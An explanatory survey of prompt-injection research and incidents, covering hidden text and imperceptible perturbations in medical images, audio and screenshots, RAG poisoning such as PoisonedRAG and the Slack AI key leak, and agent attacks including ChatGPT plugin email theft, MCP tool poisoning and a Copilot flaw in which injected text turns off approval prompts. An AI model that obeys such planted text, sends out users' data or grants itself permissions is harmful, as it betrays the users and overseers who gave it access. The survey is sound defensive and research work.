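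Other attacks contain no instruction that a person could read or hear. The attacker computes many small changes to the pixels or the sound wave that together push the model towards a chosen output. A person may see an ordinary photograph or hear ordinary music. This method is harder than putting words on a picture, which anyone can do. It often requires access to the model's internal parameters (its weights) or to a substitute model, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

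### Why text filters miss both

A filter that inspects only text misses words inside an image. A developer could run text-recognition software on each image and pass the result to the filter, which would catch much of the readable writing. But this works only if the software checks the same version of the image that the model receives. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues mention instructions that become visible only after an image is shrunk, so a check of the full-size version could miss them.

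Text recognition doesn't help when the attacker has altered the signal, because the attack contains no words to recover. An accurate transcript of an altered meeting recording would contain only what the participants said. Detectors that examine the image itself also have trouble. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which some detectors caught explicit instructions and visible alterations but largely failed when attacks had no explicit instruction or made imperceptible changes.

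### Writing hidden in medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested readable injections on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides. They asked four models from 2024 to describe each image, then repeated the request with added text telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy. Some of this text was large and clear, while some was tiny or barely visible against its background. The team made 594 attacks in all.

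| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The right-hand column combines attacks in the typed prompt, in the medical image and in another image shown before it. Attacks in the earlier image were less harmful overall.

Hiding the text made little difference with GPT-4o and Reka Core, but with Claude 3 Opus the miss rate was 69% for clear text and only 14% for faint text. Claude 3 Opus may have been unable to read the faint text. If so, models that are better at reading such text could be easier to attack.

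Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the models to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and doing both. None of these defenses protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core, but the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

The study used few patients, and even without an attack the models missed too many cancers to be used without supervision. An attacker would also have to alter an image before it reached the model. The researchers suggest this could happen through a malicious browser extension, or when an outside clinic supplies scans on a disc. Someone with that much access could perhaps replace the whole scan, though adding a line of text is easier.

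Some of the same researchers then tested four models on surgical video. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) used 100 clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a surgical sponge. The most accurate model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 71% when misleading text appeared briefly at the start of a clip, and to 50% when the text stayed on screen throughout. With the text on screen throughout, the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%.

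A smaller test used ten clips of bleeding with added text that said there was no bleeding. Obvious text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%, while text disguised as information from the equipment lowered it only to 93%. Both versions lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%. Because the text was a false statement rather than a command, the models were accepting bad evidence more than obeying an attacker. A filter that looks for instructions might miss such a statement even if it could read the image.

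### Altered recordings and images

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt injection through recordings with no audible instruction. The attacker alters a recording that someone else will give to an assistant, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify, without knowing what that person will ask. The researchers used the weights of 13 audio models to alter 15-second clips, then tested each clip with 100 requests they had not used to make it.

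The attacks tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour, including refusing the user's request, giving out a phishing link and using a tool without permission. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% by kind. One model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to control, with averages of 15% to 42% for misbehaviour that did not involve tools. The researchers attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker less room for fine adjustments. Two other models that convert sound into tokens have more than 16,300.

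Three of the models could call tools. In the most demanding test, the recording had to make the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to someone else. This worked in 95% of attempts on Ultravox, 83% on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, which stopped the attack.

Chen and colleagues also sent clips to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Between 41% and 65% of attempts led to unauthorised tool use. The researchers had chosen clips that already worked on their own copies of related models, so a newly made clip would probably succeed less often.

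Prompts that warned the models about injection helped little. Asking a model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. A detector that measured how much weight the model gave to the recording and to the user's request caught 93% of attacks, but only 69% when the researchers adapted the attack to avoid it.

The method requires access to a model's weights, and clips made for one family of models do not transfer well to another. It also works less well in long recordings. On the smallest model, a 15-second altered passage succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording but 58% in a ten-minute one. The study used no human listeners, so the claim that people would not notice the changes rests on acoustic measurements. These compared the altered clips with copies of the originals to which the researchers had added natural echo, so someone who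 knew the original might notice a difference.

*AgentHijack* (2026) tested a comparable attack with images. An altered image patch was placed on a web page, where an agent would see it in a screenshot, to make the agent run commands. The patches often changed the model's output, but much of this effect was lost before the agent acted, because its software had to interpret the output as a valid command and carry it out. Some attacks still affected the test machines. The attacker had to control content on the page and prepare the patch for the particular model and software.

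### Screenshots and agents that use them

In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (October 2025), Chaikin and Sahib of the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Comet, a rival browser made by Perplexity. Comet's users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask its AI assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib put text on a page in a colour that people could hardly distinguish from the background. When a user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the text and gave it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The text then directed the assistant to misuse its browser tools.

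Brave's researchers suspected that Comet used text recognition but could not be sure, because its code is not public. If it did, a filter placed after that step could have inspected the instruction. The researchers reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1 and published it on October 21. Their post shows that the attack was possible but gives no success rate.

Chaikin and Sahib also tested a browser called Fellou. It showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones on a page the user had only asked it to open. Hiding an instruction helps an attacker when a person might look at the page first, but matters less when an agent browses alone.

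A Comet user had to choose to take a screenshot, but an agent that operates a computer takes its own throughout a task. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues describe agents that receive only these images and use them to decide where to click next. Such an agent receives everything on a page as part of an image, including advertisements, pop-ups and strangers' comments. An attacker can therefore turn an ordinary text injection into a multimodal one just by posting it where the agent will look, without tampering with a hospital's files or knowing anything about the model's weights. According to Anthropic, an attacker who gains influence over a browser agent could exploit actions such as opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

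Agents that operate phone apps have the same problem. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents on images of ten mobile apps with content injected where users can post, and all five were vulnerable. Realistic-looking injections were no more likely to succeed than less realistic ones, so a filter for content that seems out of place would be unreliable. The test stopped at each agent's first wrong action, so it does not measure how much harm would have resulted.

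Conversely, a defence that inspects only the screenshot can miss evidence in the page's code. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built pop-ups that looked like normal sign-in notices, security checks or permission requests. The buttons led to an attacker's site or started a download, but the address appeared only in the code. Pop-ups adapted to each defence hijacked small open models in more than 90% of runs on average. Retraining one detector on the original pop-ups stopped all of those. However, it raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from about 1% to 39% for agents that saw only screenshots, and to 77% for agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

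### How current commercial models perform

Larger commercial models resist many of these attacks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) repeated an earlier set of visual attacks on recent frontier models. Pop-ups led to an attempted harmful action in 1 of 30 runs. Malicious text within a page's normal content did so in 5 of 20, although login pages blocked most of those attempts. This is the most direct 2026 measurement of visual injection on leading models, but 50 runs give only a rough estimate.

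Saban also ran 140 handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while they carried out multi-step browser tasks. None succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. These agents received a text description of the page as well as screenshots. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 42% to 98%, often on models that are now retired. Saban thinks the main difference is that the earlier researchers used automated methods to find effective wording. An inexpensive automated attack with five attempts per case also failed on both models, but that is little evidence of how an attacker who can keep trying would do.

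The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical screen without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. These results are for whole agents, so they don't show how well the models resist instructions in images alone. Comparing companies is even harder because they don't all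 publish the same tests. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for computer-operating and browser agents. OpenAI had published one only for connectors, which link a model to other services, and Google had published none.

### A separate category or a means of delivery

Some researchers see the medium as only a way to deliver an injection. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, list attacks through images and audio as a form of indirect injection, alongside those in web pages and emails. Chen and colleagues likewise classify audio attacks as direct or indirect by who makes them.

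The argument for treating multimodal injection as a separate category is that detection and testing differ. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues could not use one of their detectors with screenshot-only agents because it needed the page's text. Opus 4.6's contrasting results on coding and screen tasks also suggest that a good score in one setting may not carry over to another, although those settings differ in more than the medium.

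Knowing who made an attack is more useful for predicting who will be harmed than knowing its medium, so there is a good case for treating the medium as a delivery method when assessing risk. Developers who do this still need to test their products with images and recordings, because a filter that passes every text-based test may never process an instruction contained in one of these.

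## RAG poisoning

In multimodal attacks, the hidden text and altered recordings only had to be in the page or file given to the model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search chooses what the model reads, so an attacker who plants a document must both get the search to return it and use it to influence the model.

### How a RAG system finds its material

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual RAG design. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits each document into passages, a step called chunking. The passages should be short enough to stay on one subject but long enough to keep their meaning. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors, and the software stores the vectors in a database.

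Suppose an employee asks the office assistant how much leave they can carry over to next year. The software converts the question into a vector and compares it with the stored ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the similarity between a question Q and a passage T as

S(Q, T) = Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(T) )

where f_Q and f_T convert questions and passages into vectors, and Sim measures how close two vectors are. The system selects the k passages with the highest scores, and many systems use another model to refine the order. It then places these passages in the context with the question, and the model writes its answer from them.

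Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted passage P that should make the system answer Q with the attacker's chosen answer R:

- **Retrieval condition.** P must be among the k passages that the search returns for Q.
- **Generation condition.** The model must answer R when it reads P as context for Q.

In further tests, passages that met only one condition rarely produced the false answer. On one set of questions, the search always returned passages that matched the question but did not support the false answer, and the model gave that answer 3% of the time. Other passages were optimised to control the model's answer, but the search never returned them, and the model gave the false answer 2% of the time.

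### The PoisonedRAG experiment

Zou and colleagues designed their attack, PoisonedRAG, to meet both conditions. They tested it on three standard question sets, each with its own database: Natural Questions (2.7 million passages from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from the web). For each set, they chose 100 questions, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five passages per question. In the harder version of the test, the attacker could not see the database, the search system or the model. Across eight models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and versions of Meta's LLaMA 2, the attacker's answer appeared for 88% to 99% of the questions.

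The size of the database gave little protection, because a planted passage competes only with passages on the same subject. In a further test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded for 94% to 100% of the questions.

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, the system retrieved five passages per question, the same number that the attacker had planted. On Natural Questions, about 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, so the model seldom had much true evidence to weigh against them. The success rate fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this displacement of evidence as a neglected weakness of systems with limited context space. Later attacks need fewer planted texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025)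 and *ToxicRAG* (2026) both limit the attacker to one per question, and the 2025 paper reports better results than previous attacks.

PoisonedRAG's attacker also had to know the question in advance, though not its exact wording. When the researchers rephrased the questions, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. All the questions had short factual answers, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended requests.

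The experiment also assumed that the attacker could add text to the database. This is realistic for a system that collects web pages, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's internal files are harder to reach without an insider. But *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that some companies feed product reviews and support tickets into the same database, and anyone can write those.

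*Confundo* (2026) identifies another gap between such experiments and real products. Real systems split documents before storing them, but researchers often used texts so short that splitting made no difference. A company that tries the older attacks on its own product may therefore see weak effects and wrongly conclude that the product is safe. *Confundo* trains a model to write planted text that remains effective after splitting.

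### Planted falsehoods and planted instructions

People use "RAG poisoning" for planting either false information or instructions, but only planted instructions are prompt injection in the strict sense. They tell the model to do something that neither the developer nor the user asked for. A PoisonedRAG passage contains false information and no instruction. It might state that Tim Cook has become the head of OpenAI, so that a model asked who runs OpenAI gives the wrong answer while still following the developer's and user's instructions. Those instructions also remained in force when misleading captions on surgical videos lowered models' accuracy.

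Zou and colleagues compared the two using PaLM 2, again with five planted passages per question.

| Question set | Success with falsehoods | Planted share of retrieved passages | Success with instructions | Planted share of retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 96% | 62% | 73% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 89% | 71% | 75% |

Planted falsehoods succeeded more often than planted instructions on every dataset, but much of the difference seems to arise because the search returned the falsehoods more often. On HotpotQA, where it returned nearly all the planted passages of both kinds, the gap was only six percentage points. These instructions only told the model which answer to give, but an attacker can also use instructions to try to make the model do things a falsehood cannot, such as reveal other material in the context.

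Planted instructions and planted falsehoods also require different defences. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a question together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that did not fit what the user wanted. It caught 99.4% of the planted instructions in its test and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless examples, but it caught only two of 300 falsehoods from PoisonedRAG. A simple keyword filter caught 69% of the instructions and none of the falsehoods.

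Rai generated the training and test examples in the same way and did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, so 99.4% is probably too optimistic for real use. The failure on falsehoods is more likely to generalise, because a false passage may look exactly like a true one, and a detector can't tell them apart without independent information about the facts.

### Slack AI

In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed how a planted instruction could expose private data in Slack, a widely used workplace messaging service. Slack's assistant, Slack AI, answers questions using a company's messages. Willison (2024), in *20th August 2024*, describes it as a RAG-style search of public and private data that the user can access. It covers the user's private channels and all the company's public channels, including those the user has never joined.

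PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes the attack. A user had stored an API key, a code that gives software access to a service, in a private channel that nobody else could read. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. When the user later asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the user's message and the attacker's.

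Slack AI followed the instruction and displayed a fake error message instead of the key. The message included a link for logging in again, which led to the attacker's server and contained the key in its web address. If the user clicked, the attacker could read the key in the server's records. The attacker never gained access to the private channel and did not need to know the key in advance.

The user had little chance of tracing the problem because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of ordinary search results. In a second demonstration, Slack AI showed a phishing link to a user who had asked about a colleague's messages, but this time it cited the attacker's channel.

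PromptArmor reported the flaw on August 14 and answered Slack's questions over the next two days. On August 19, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which all members of the workspace could search, and that this was "intended behavior". This explained why Slack AI could read the attacker's message, but PromptArmor had complained that the message could make Slack AI leak a private message.

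PromptArmor published its findings on August 20, and Slack released a patch the same day. In a statement on August 21, Slack (2024) said someone with an account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances". Slack said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data and did not explain what the patch changed.

PromptArmor wrote that attackers could steal anything a user put in a private channel, while Slack's statement focused on how many conditions the attack depended on. The attack required an account, a question that brought up both messages, and a click. The later EchoLeak attack did not need the click. PromptArmor gave no success rate.

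On August 14, Slack AI had also started to use uploaded files in its answers. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change, but thought it highly likely that an outsider without an account could now attack by getting an employee to upload a document with hidden instructions.

### Changing the question as well

An attacker who plants falsehoods in a database must guess what people will ask. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to guess, but requires the attacker to also alter the user's question on its way to the system, perhaps through a compromised browser plugin or an intermediate server. The attacker adds text that steers both the search and the model towards a question the attacker has chosen, for which the database already contains planted falsehoods. The attacker wants the reply to contain the same false statement, such as the wrong director for the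 film *Inception*, whatever the user asks.

With five planted passages, the attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on Natural Questions. It beat PoisonedRAG by 4 to 16 percentage points on seven of the eight models, and both attacks reached 100% on the eighth. On MS-MARCO, the attack succeeded about 30% of the time with one planted passage and more than 90% of the time with five.

Wang and colleagues found that the attack can fail when the search doesn't return the planted passages, when the model refuses or ignores the added instruction, or when genuine passages outweigh the false ones. For example, the attack's success rate against one small model on MS-MARCO fell from 97% to 82% when the system retrieved ten passages instead of five.

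The comparison with PoisonedRAG is imperfect because PoisonedRAG gives a false answer to the user's question, while this attack may answer a different one, which people would probably notice. Someone who can rewrite a user's messages could also do harm without touching the database. The result is more useful as a warning that a system should check for changes to the question as well as to its documents.

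### Agents that search repeatedly

An ordinary RAG system searches once. In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe this as a loop. At step t, the agent has a working memory M_t containing the question, its reasoning and the material found so far. It uses this memory to choose its next action, and if it searches, it adds the result o_t:

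M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {o_t}

A planted passage can therefore affect both the agent's next search and its final answer. But the agent also has more chances to find evidence against the passage.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *KidnapRAG* that searching repeatedly gave good protection against an older attack, PoisonedRAG. They tested four open-weight models on questions that require several pieces of evidence, and PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer in at most 10% of cases. But it still lowered accuracy: with Llama 3.3, the share of HotpotQA questions answered correctly fell from 75% to 56%.

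Choi and colleagues then tried an attack that used several planted documents to draw the agent away from the original question over successive searches. The agent gave the attacker's answer in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and question set, and Llama 3.3's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 20%. The attacker had no access to the system's internal workings but could see the search queries the system showed users. The planted documents also had to be in the collection the agent searched. The experiment did not measure how easily an attacker could get pages into real web search results.

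Zou and colleagues had earlier reported success rates of 52% to 72% for PoisonedRAG against a simple agent. Better agents may explain part of the drop to 10% or less, but the attackers' goals also differed. Zou and colleagues' attacker wanted a plausible wrong answer, while Choi and colleagues' wanted a fixed harmful response, which is probably harder to get.

### What defences achieve

Defences against planted instructions have clearly improved. Ahmed and colleagues combined three: a check on the user's message, a step that labels each retrieved text with its source and gives it no authority over the developer's instructions, and a check on the answer. They tested the combination on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, with instructions planted in both user messages and retrieved documents. It reduced the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, compared with 38.6% for the best single defence,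 and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs. The attacks that still succeed matter more in a shared document store than in a private chat because a planted document, like a planted web page, can reach many users.

Falsehoods are harder to filter out. Zou and colleagues tried removing duplicate passages, which had no effect, and looking for unnatural text, which flagged too many genuine passages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that any defence based only on the surface of the text is weak because the attacker controls that text. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) similarly objects to filters in general because they assume a system can recognise poisoned passages even when attackers have adapted them to avoid detection.

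In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) tested their filter against an attacker who knew how it worked and reworded the planted passages. The filter compares passages using a second embedding model, looks for structures typical of attacks, and has a language model check whether the evidence is consistent. Adding the consistency check reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy by 18 percentage points when there was no attack. It also added 16 to 19 seconds to each question, which is a long wait in a chat.

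*RAGuard* (2026) instead trains the search system to rank poisoned passages lower, so that fewer reach the model. The paper does not test this defense against PoisonedRAG and describes that test as the most important next step.

A system can also control who adds documents and record where each one came from, as Wang and colleagues recommend. These controls would make it harder for outsiders to plant text, and they don't depend on recognising false statements. They would not have been enough to stop the attack on Slack AI, where the attacker had a valid account and was allowed to post in a public channel. Stopping it would also have required keeping the attacker's message away from the user's private data, or at least preventing the assistant from putting that data into a link.

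## Agentic and cross-plugin injection

Slack AI could only write answers, so the attacker still needed a person to click a link. An agent can open the link itself. Depending on its tools, it may also read files, send mail or run programs, and an attacker can use injected text to misuse each of those abilities against the person who granted them.

### The agent loop

An agent's software repeats a short cycle. It gives the model the context, and the model either writes a final answer or chooses a tool and fills in the details, such as the recipient and text of an email. The software then calls the tool, adds the output to the context and gives the longer context to the model again. At step t,

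a_t = Model(C_t)

o_t = Tool(a_t)

C_{t+1} = C_t + a_t + o_t

where C_t is the context, a_t is the action the model chooses, o_t is the tool's output, and "+" means adding text to the end. Agentic RAG is the special case in which the only tool is a search.

If the agent opens a web page at step 3 and the page contains an injected instruction, the instruction becomes part of o_3 and stays in the context for every later step, unless the software shortens the context and drops it. A chatbot that reads the same page may give one bad reply, but the agent still has to choose all its remaining actions, and the instruction can influence any of them. The instruction can also set out a series of actions, each using the result of the one before, which the model carries out over several turns of the loop while the user may see only the final answer.

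Injected text can also arrive before the first step, in the tool descriptions that the software puts in the context so the model can call them, or in the project instruction files that coding agents load. When several agents work together, one agent's reply enters another's context much as a tool's output would.

### The confused deputy

The tool receives only the action a_t, with no record of the text that led the model to choose it. If a user has let an agent read their mail, the agent's requests pass the mail service's permission check and are answered, whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted them.

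An agent in this position is a confused deputy, a term David C applies to language models. The attacker uses the agent's access to the mail, so they don't need to steal a password or break into the mail service.

The best-known example is cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site or device. The request might change the firewall settings on the visitor's home router, which accepts it because it comes from the owner's browser. Web developers commonly prevent this by putting a secret value in their forms, which other sites cannot read, and rejecting requests that lack it. This check is hard to apply to agents because the user's request and the attacker's instruction both reach the tool through the same model.

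### The web page that fetched a user's mail

In spring 2023, OpenAI was adding plugins to ChatGPT. Some could read web pages, while others could act on a user's accounts with other companies. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had ChatGPT open a web page containing an instruction to search for flights. ChatGPT ran the search with Expedia's plugin, although Rehberger had asked it only to open the page.

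A flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more authority. He chose the one from Zapier, a company that connects online services. A user who installed it could let ChatGPT read their Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. He describes the resulting attack in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

The victim asked ChatGPT to visit a page using WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages. The page contained instructions to find the victim's latest email and summarize it in 20 words. Without any further action by the victim, ChatGPT found the email through Zapier, summarized it, and added the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. It then opened that address with WebPilot, which sent the summary to the attacker. ChatGPT sometimes asked for permission, so the page also included an instruction not to.

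The attacker had no access to Gmail but used the access that the user had given Zapier's plugin. WebPilot needed no special privileges, since it fetched the instruction and sent the data out through ordinary page requests.

In his May 19, 2023 post *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working attack he had seen that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it worked. He withheld the injected text at first and published it after Zapier changed its plugin to require user confirmation.

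Zapier also checked that the confirmation came from the user. If clicking a link in the chat had been enough to confirm, an attacker could have told ChatGPT to open the link. Like the secret value in a web form, the check depended on something the attacker's text could not supply.

### Cross Plugin Request Forgery

Rehberger called the attack Cross Plugin Request Forgery, after CSRF. In both, a page the user visits causes a trusted program to send a request the user never intended.

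The comparison with CSRF understates the danger in one way. A page that forges a request through a browser usually cannot read the reply, so CSRF mainly threatens actions that change something. ChatGPT read the reply and had several ways to send it on. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that this also puts operations that only read data at risk. A rule requiring confirmation only for changes would have allowed ChatGPT to fetch the email.

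After the first demonstration, OpenAI published a rule that it would reject plugins that took actions without asking the user. Rehberger checked whether OpenAI enforced the rule. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that 51 of the 445 approved plugins used OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one service act on their account with another. Rehberger tried a few of the 51 and found more vulnerable plugins. He did not report how many he tested, so the share of vulnerable plugins is unknown.

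One of them, Chat with Code, worked with GitHub, a site where programmers store code in projects called repositories. Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT use the plugin to create repositories, steal private code or make every private repository public. The attack again used WebPilot to read the page, then acted through the user's GitHub login. He wondered whether the same plugin could both deliver an instruction and carry it out, so that the attacker would not need WebPilot.

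Rehberger had contacted OpenAI at least four times about such problems, with little response. Then a user posted on Reddit that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue, which is a public note on a project, usually to report a bug. The user had Chat with Code and a web-reading plugin turned on, and nobody seems to have intended an attack. The Reddit post and Rehberger's research drew wider attention, and OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it didn't ask users for confirmation.

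That protected people from only one plugin. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to build protection into ChatGPT, such as a default block on plugins calling each other, so that safety would not depend on hundreds of developers. The block would have stopped both attacks, but it would also have made plugins less useful, since combining them was part of their appeal.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

ChatGPT's plugins worked within one company's product, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can connect to it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists three things a server can offer: resources (data to read), prompts (reusable instructions) and tools (functions the agent can call). Each tool has a written description, which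 the agent's software adds to the context.

In its *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), the security company Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could publish a seemingly harmless tool with instructions hidden in its description, a method it called tool poisoning. The model reads the whole description, while the user typically sees a shortened one.

Invariant's researchers connected Cursor, a popular coding agent, to a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read certain private files and include their contents when calling the tool. The agent followed them and sent the tool's server a configuration file, which often holds passwords for other services, and an SSH key, which programmers use to log in to remote computers. The attack relied on the user's permission to read files on their computer.

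Cursor had asked the user to approve the call, but its confirmation box hid most of what the agent was about to send, so even a careful user would have seen what looked like a request to add two numbers.

In another experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to two servers, a trustworthy one for sending email and a malicious one with the adding tool. The adding tool's description now contained instructions about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named recipient, it sent the message to the attacker instead. Invariant calls this shadowing. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, so a log of its tool calls would have listed only the trusted one.

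An attacker who controls a server can also change a tool's description, even after the user has inspected and approved it. Invariant calls this a rug pull.

In tool poisoning, the injected text is in a tool's description, whereas in Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT it arrived in a tool's output. Vendors' rankings give tool output no authority, but Damianakis and Psounis's summary of those rankings places most tool definitions alongside the developer's prompt, above the user's messages. A model that has learned such a ranking well could therefore put a poisoned description ahead of the user's instructions. A model did this in Invariant's second experiment, though the experiment doesn't show that the ranking was the cause.

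Invariant's post recommended showing users the full descriptions, controlling how data moves between servers, and "pinning" tools, which means recording a fingerprint of each approved description and rejecting any later change. It did not announce a vendor's fix. Pinning would stop a rug pull but not a description that was malicious from the start. Ten days later the company released a scanner for such problems, described in Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Invariant sells security products for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the warning, but it published enough detail for others to repeat the experiments.

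An attack can also come through a legitimate server. Maloyan and Namiot describe one on GitHub's MCP server in which an attacker posts instructions in a public issue. When a developer's agent reads the issue through the server, it follows the instructions, uses the same server to read private data, and puts that data in a reply or a proposed code change. The agent can do this because the developer's access token, which works like a password, covers both public and private projects. This answers the question Rehberger raised about Chat with Code, because the attack uses a single tool both to deliver the instructions and to steal the data.

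### Code execution through GitHub Copilot

Coding agents have especially broad authority because programmers want them to edit files and run commands. Many ask for approval before each command. In 2025, Rehberger found that injected text could make GitHub Copilot turn off its own approval step. (GitHub Copilot is separate from the Microsoft 365 Copilot that EchoLeak affected.)

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot, when working as an agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, could change files in the user's project without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, including one that let Copilot use all its tools without approval. Copilot could therefore give itself permissions that only the user should have been able to grant.

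Rehberger put an instruction in a source code file, but a web page, a GitHub issue or a tool's output could also have carried it. When a developer asked Copilot about the file, Copilot changed the setting and then ran a command. In the main demonstration, the command opened the computer's calculator, a traditional and harmless way to show that an attacker can run any program. Rehberger also got Copilot to download malware and connect the machine to a server from which an attacker could control it.

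The attack on ChatGPT had been limited to what its plugins could do. The attack on Copilot let the attacker do anything the developer's account could do on that computer, whether or not Copilot had a tool for it.

Rehberger reported the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-53773, on June 29, 2025. Microsoft told him it was already tracking the issue, and fixed it in August. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk had found it independently, which suggests that it wasn't hard to discover. According to Maloyan and Namiot, the fix requires the user to explicitly turn on automatic approval. The flaw also affected Visual Studio 2022, a separate program. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists the affected versions as 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12.

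MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official record, includes an assessment from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On August 13, CISA knew of no exploitation and judged that an attacker could not readily automate the attack, but it rated the technical impact as "total". According to the record, the attack also requires some action by the user. In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Copilot about a file, which is a normal use of the product.

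Rehberger also tried writing the instruction in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable. Models often refused the instruction, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about unusual characters.

### Credentials taken from coding agents

The victims of the Copilot attack would have been individual developers at their own computers. Many projects also run agents automatically on GitHub's machines. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes agents that sort new issues, review proposed changes and write code. These agents commonly hold an access token for the project, and anyone with a GitHub account can trigger many of them, for example by opening an issue.

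Microsoft explains that the automation service, GitHub Actions, starts a temporary computer called a runner when something happens in a repository. The runner may hold passwords for publishing software or using cloud services. Developers designed this system for programs that follow fixed steps, such as running tests. An agent on the same runner reads strangers' text and decides what to do next, with access to any passwords stored there.

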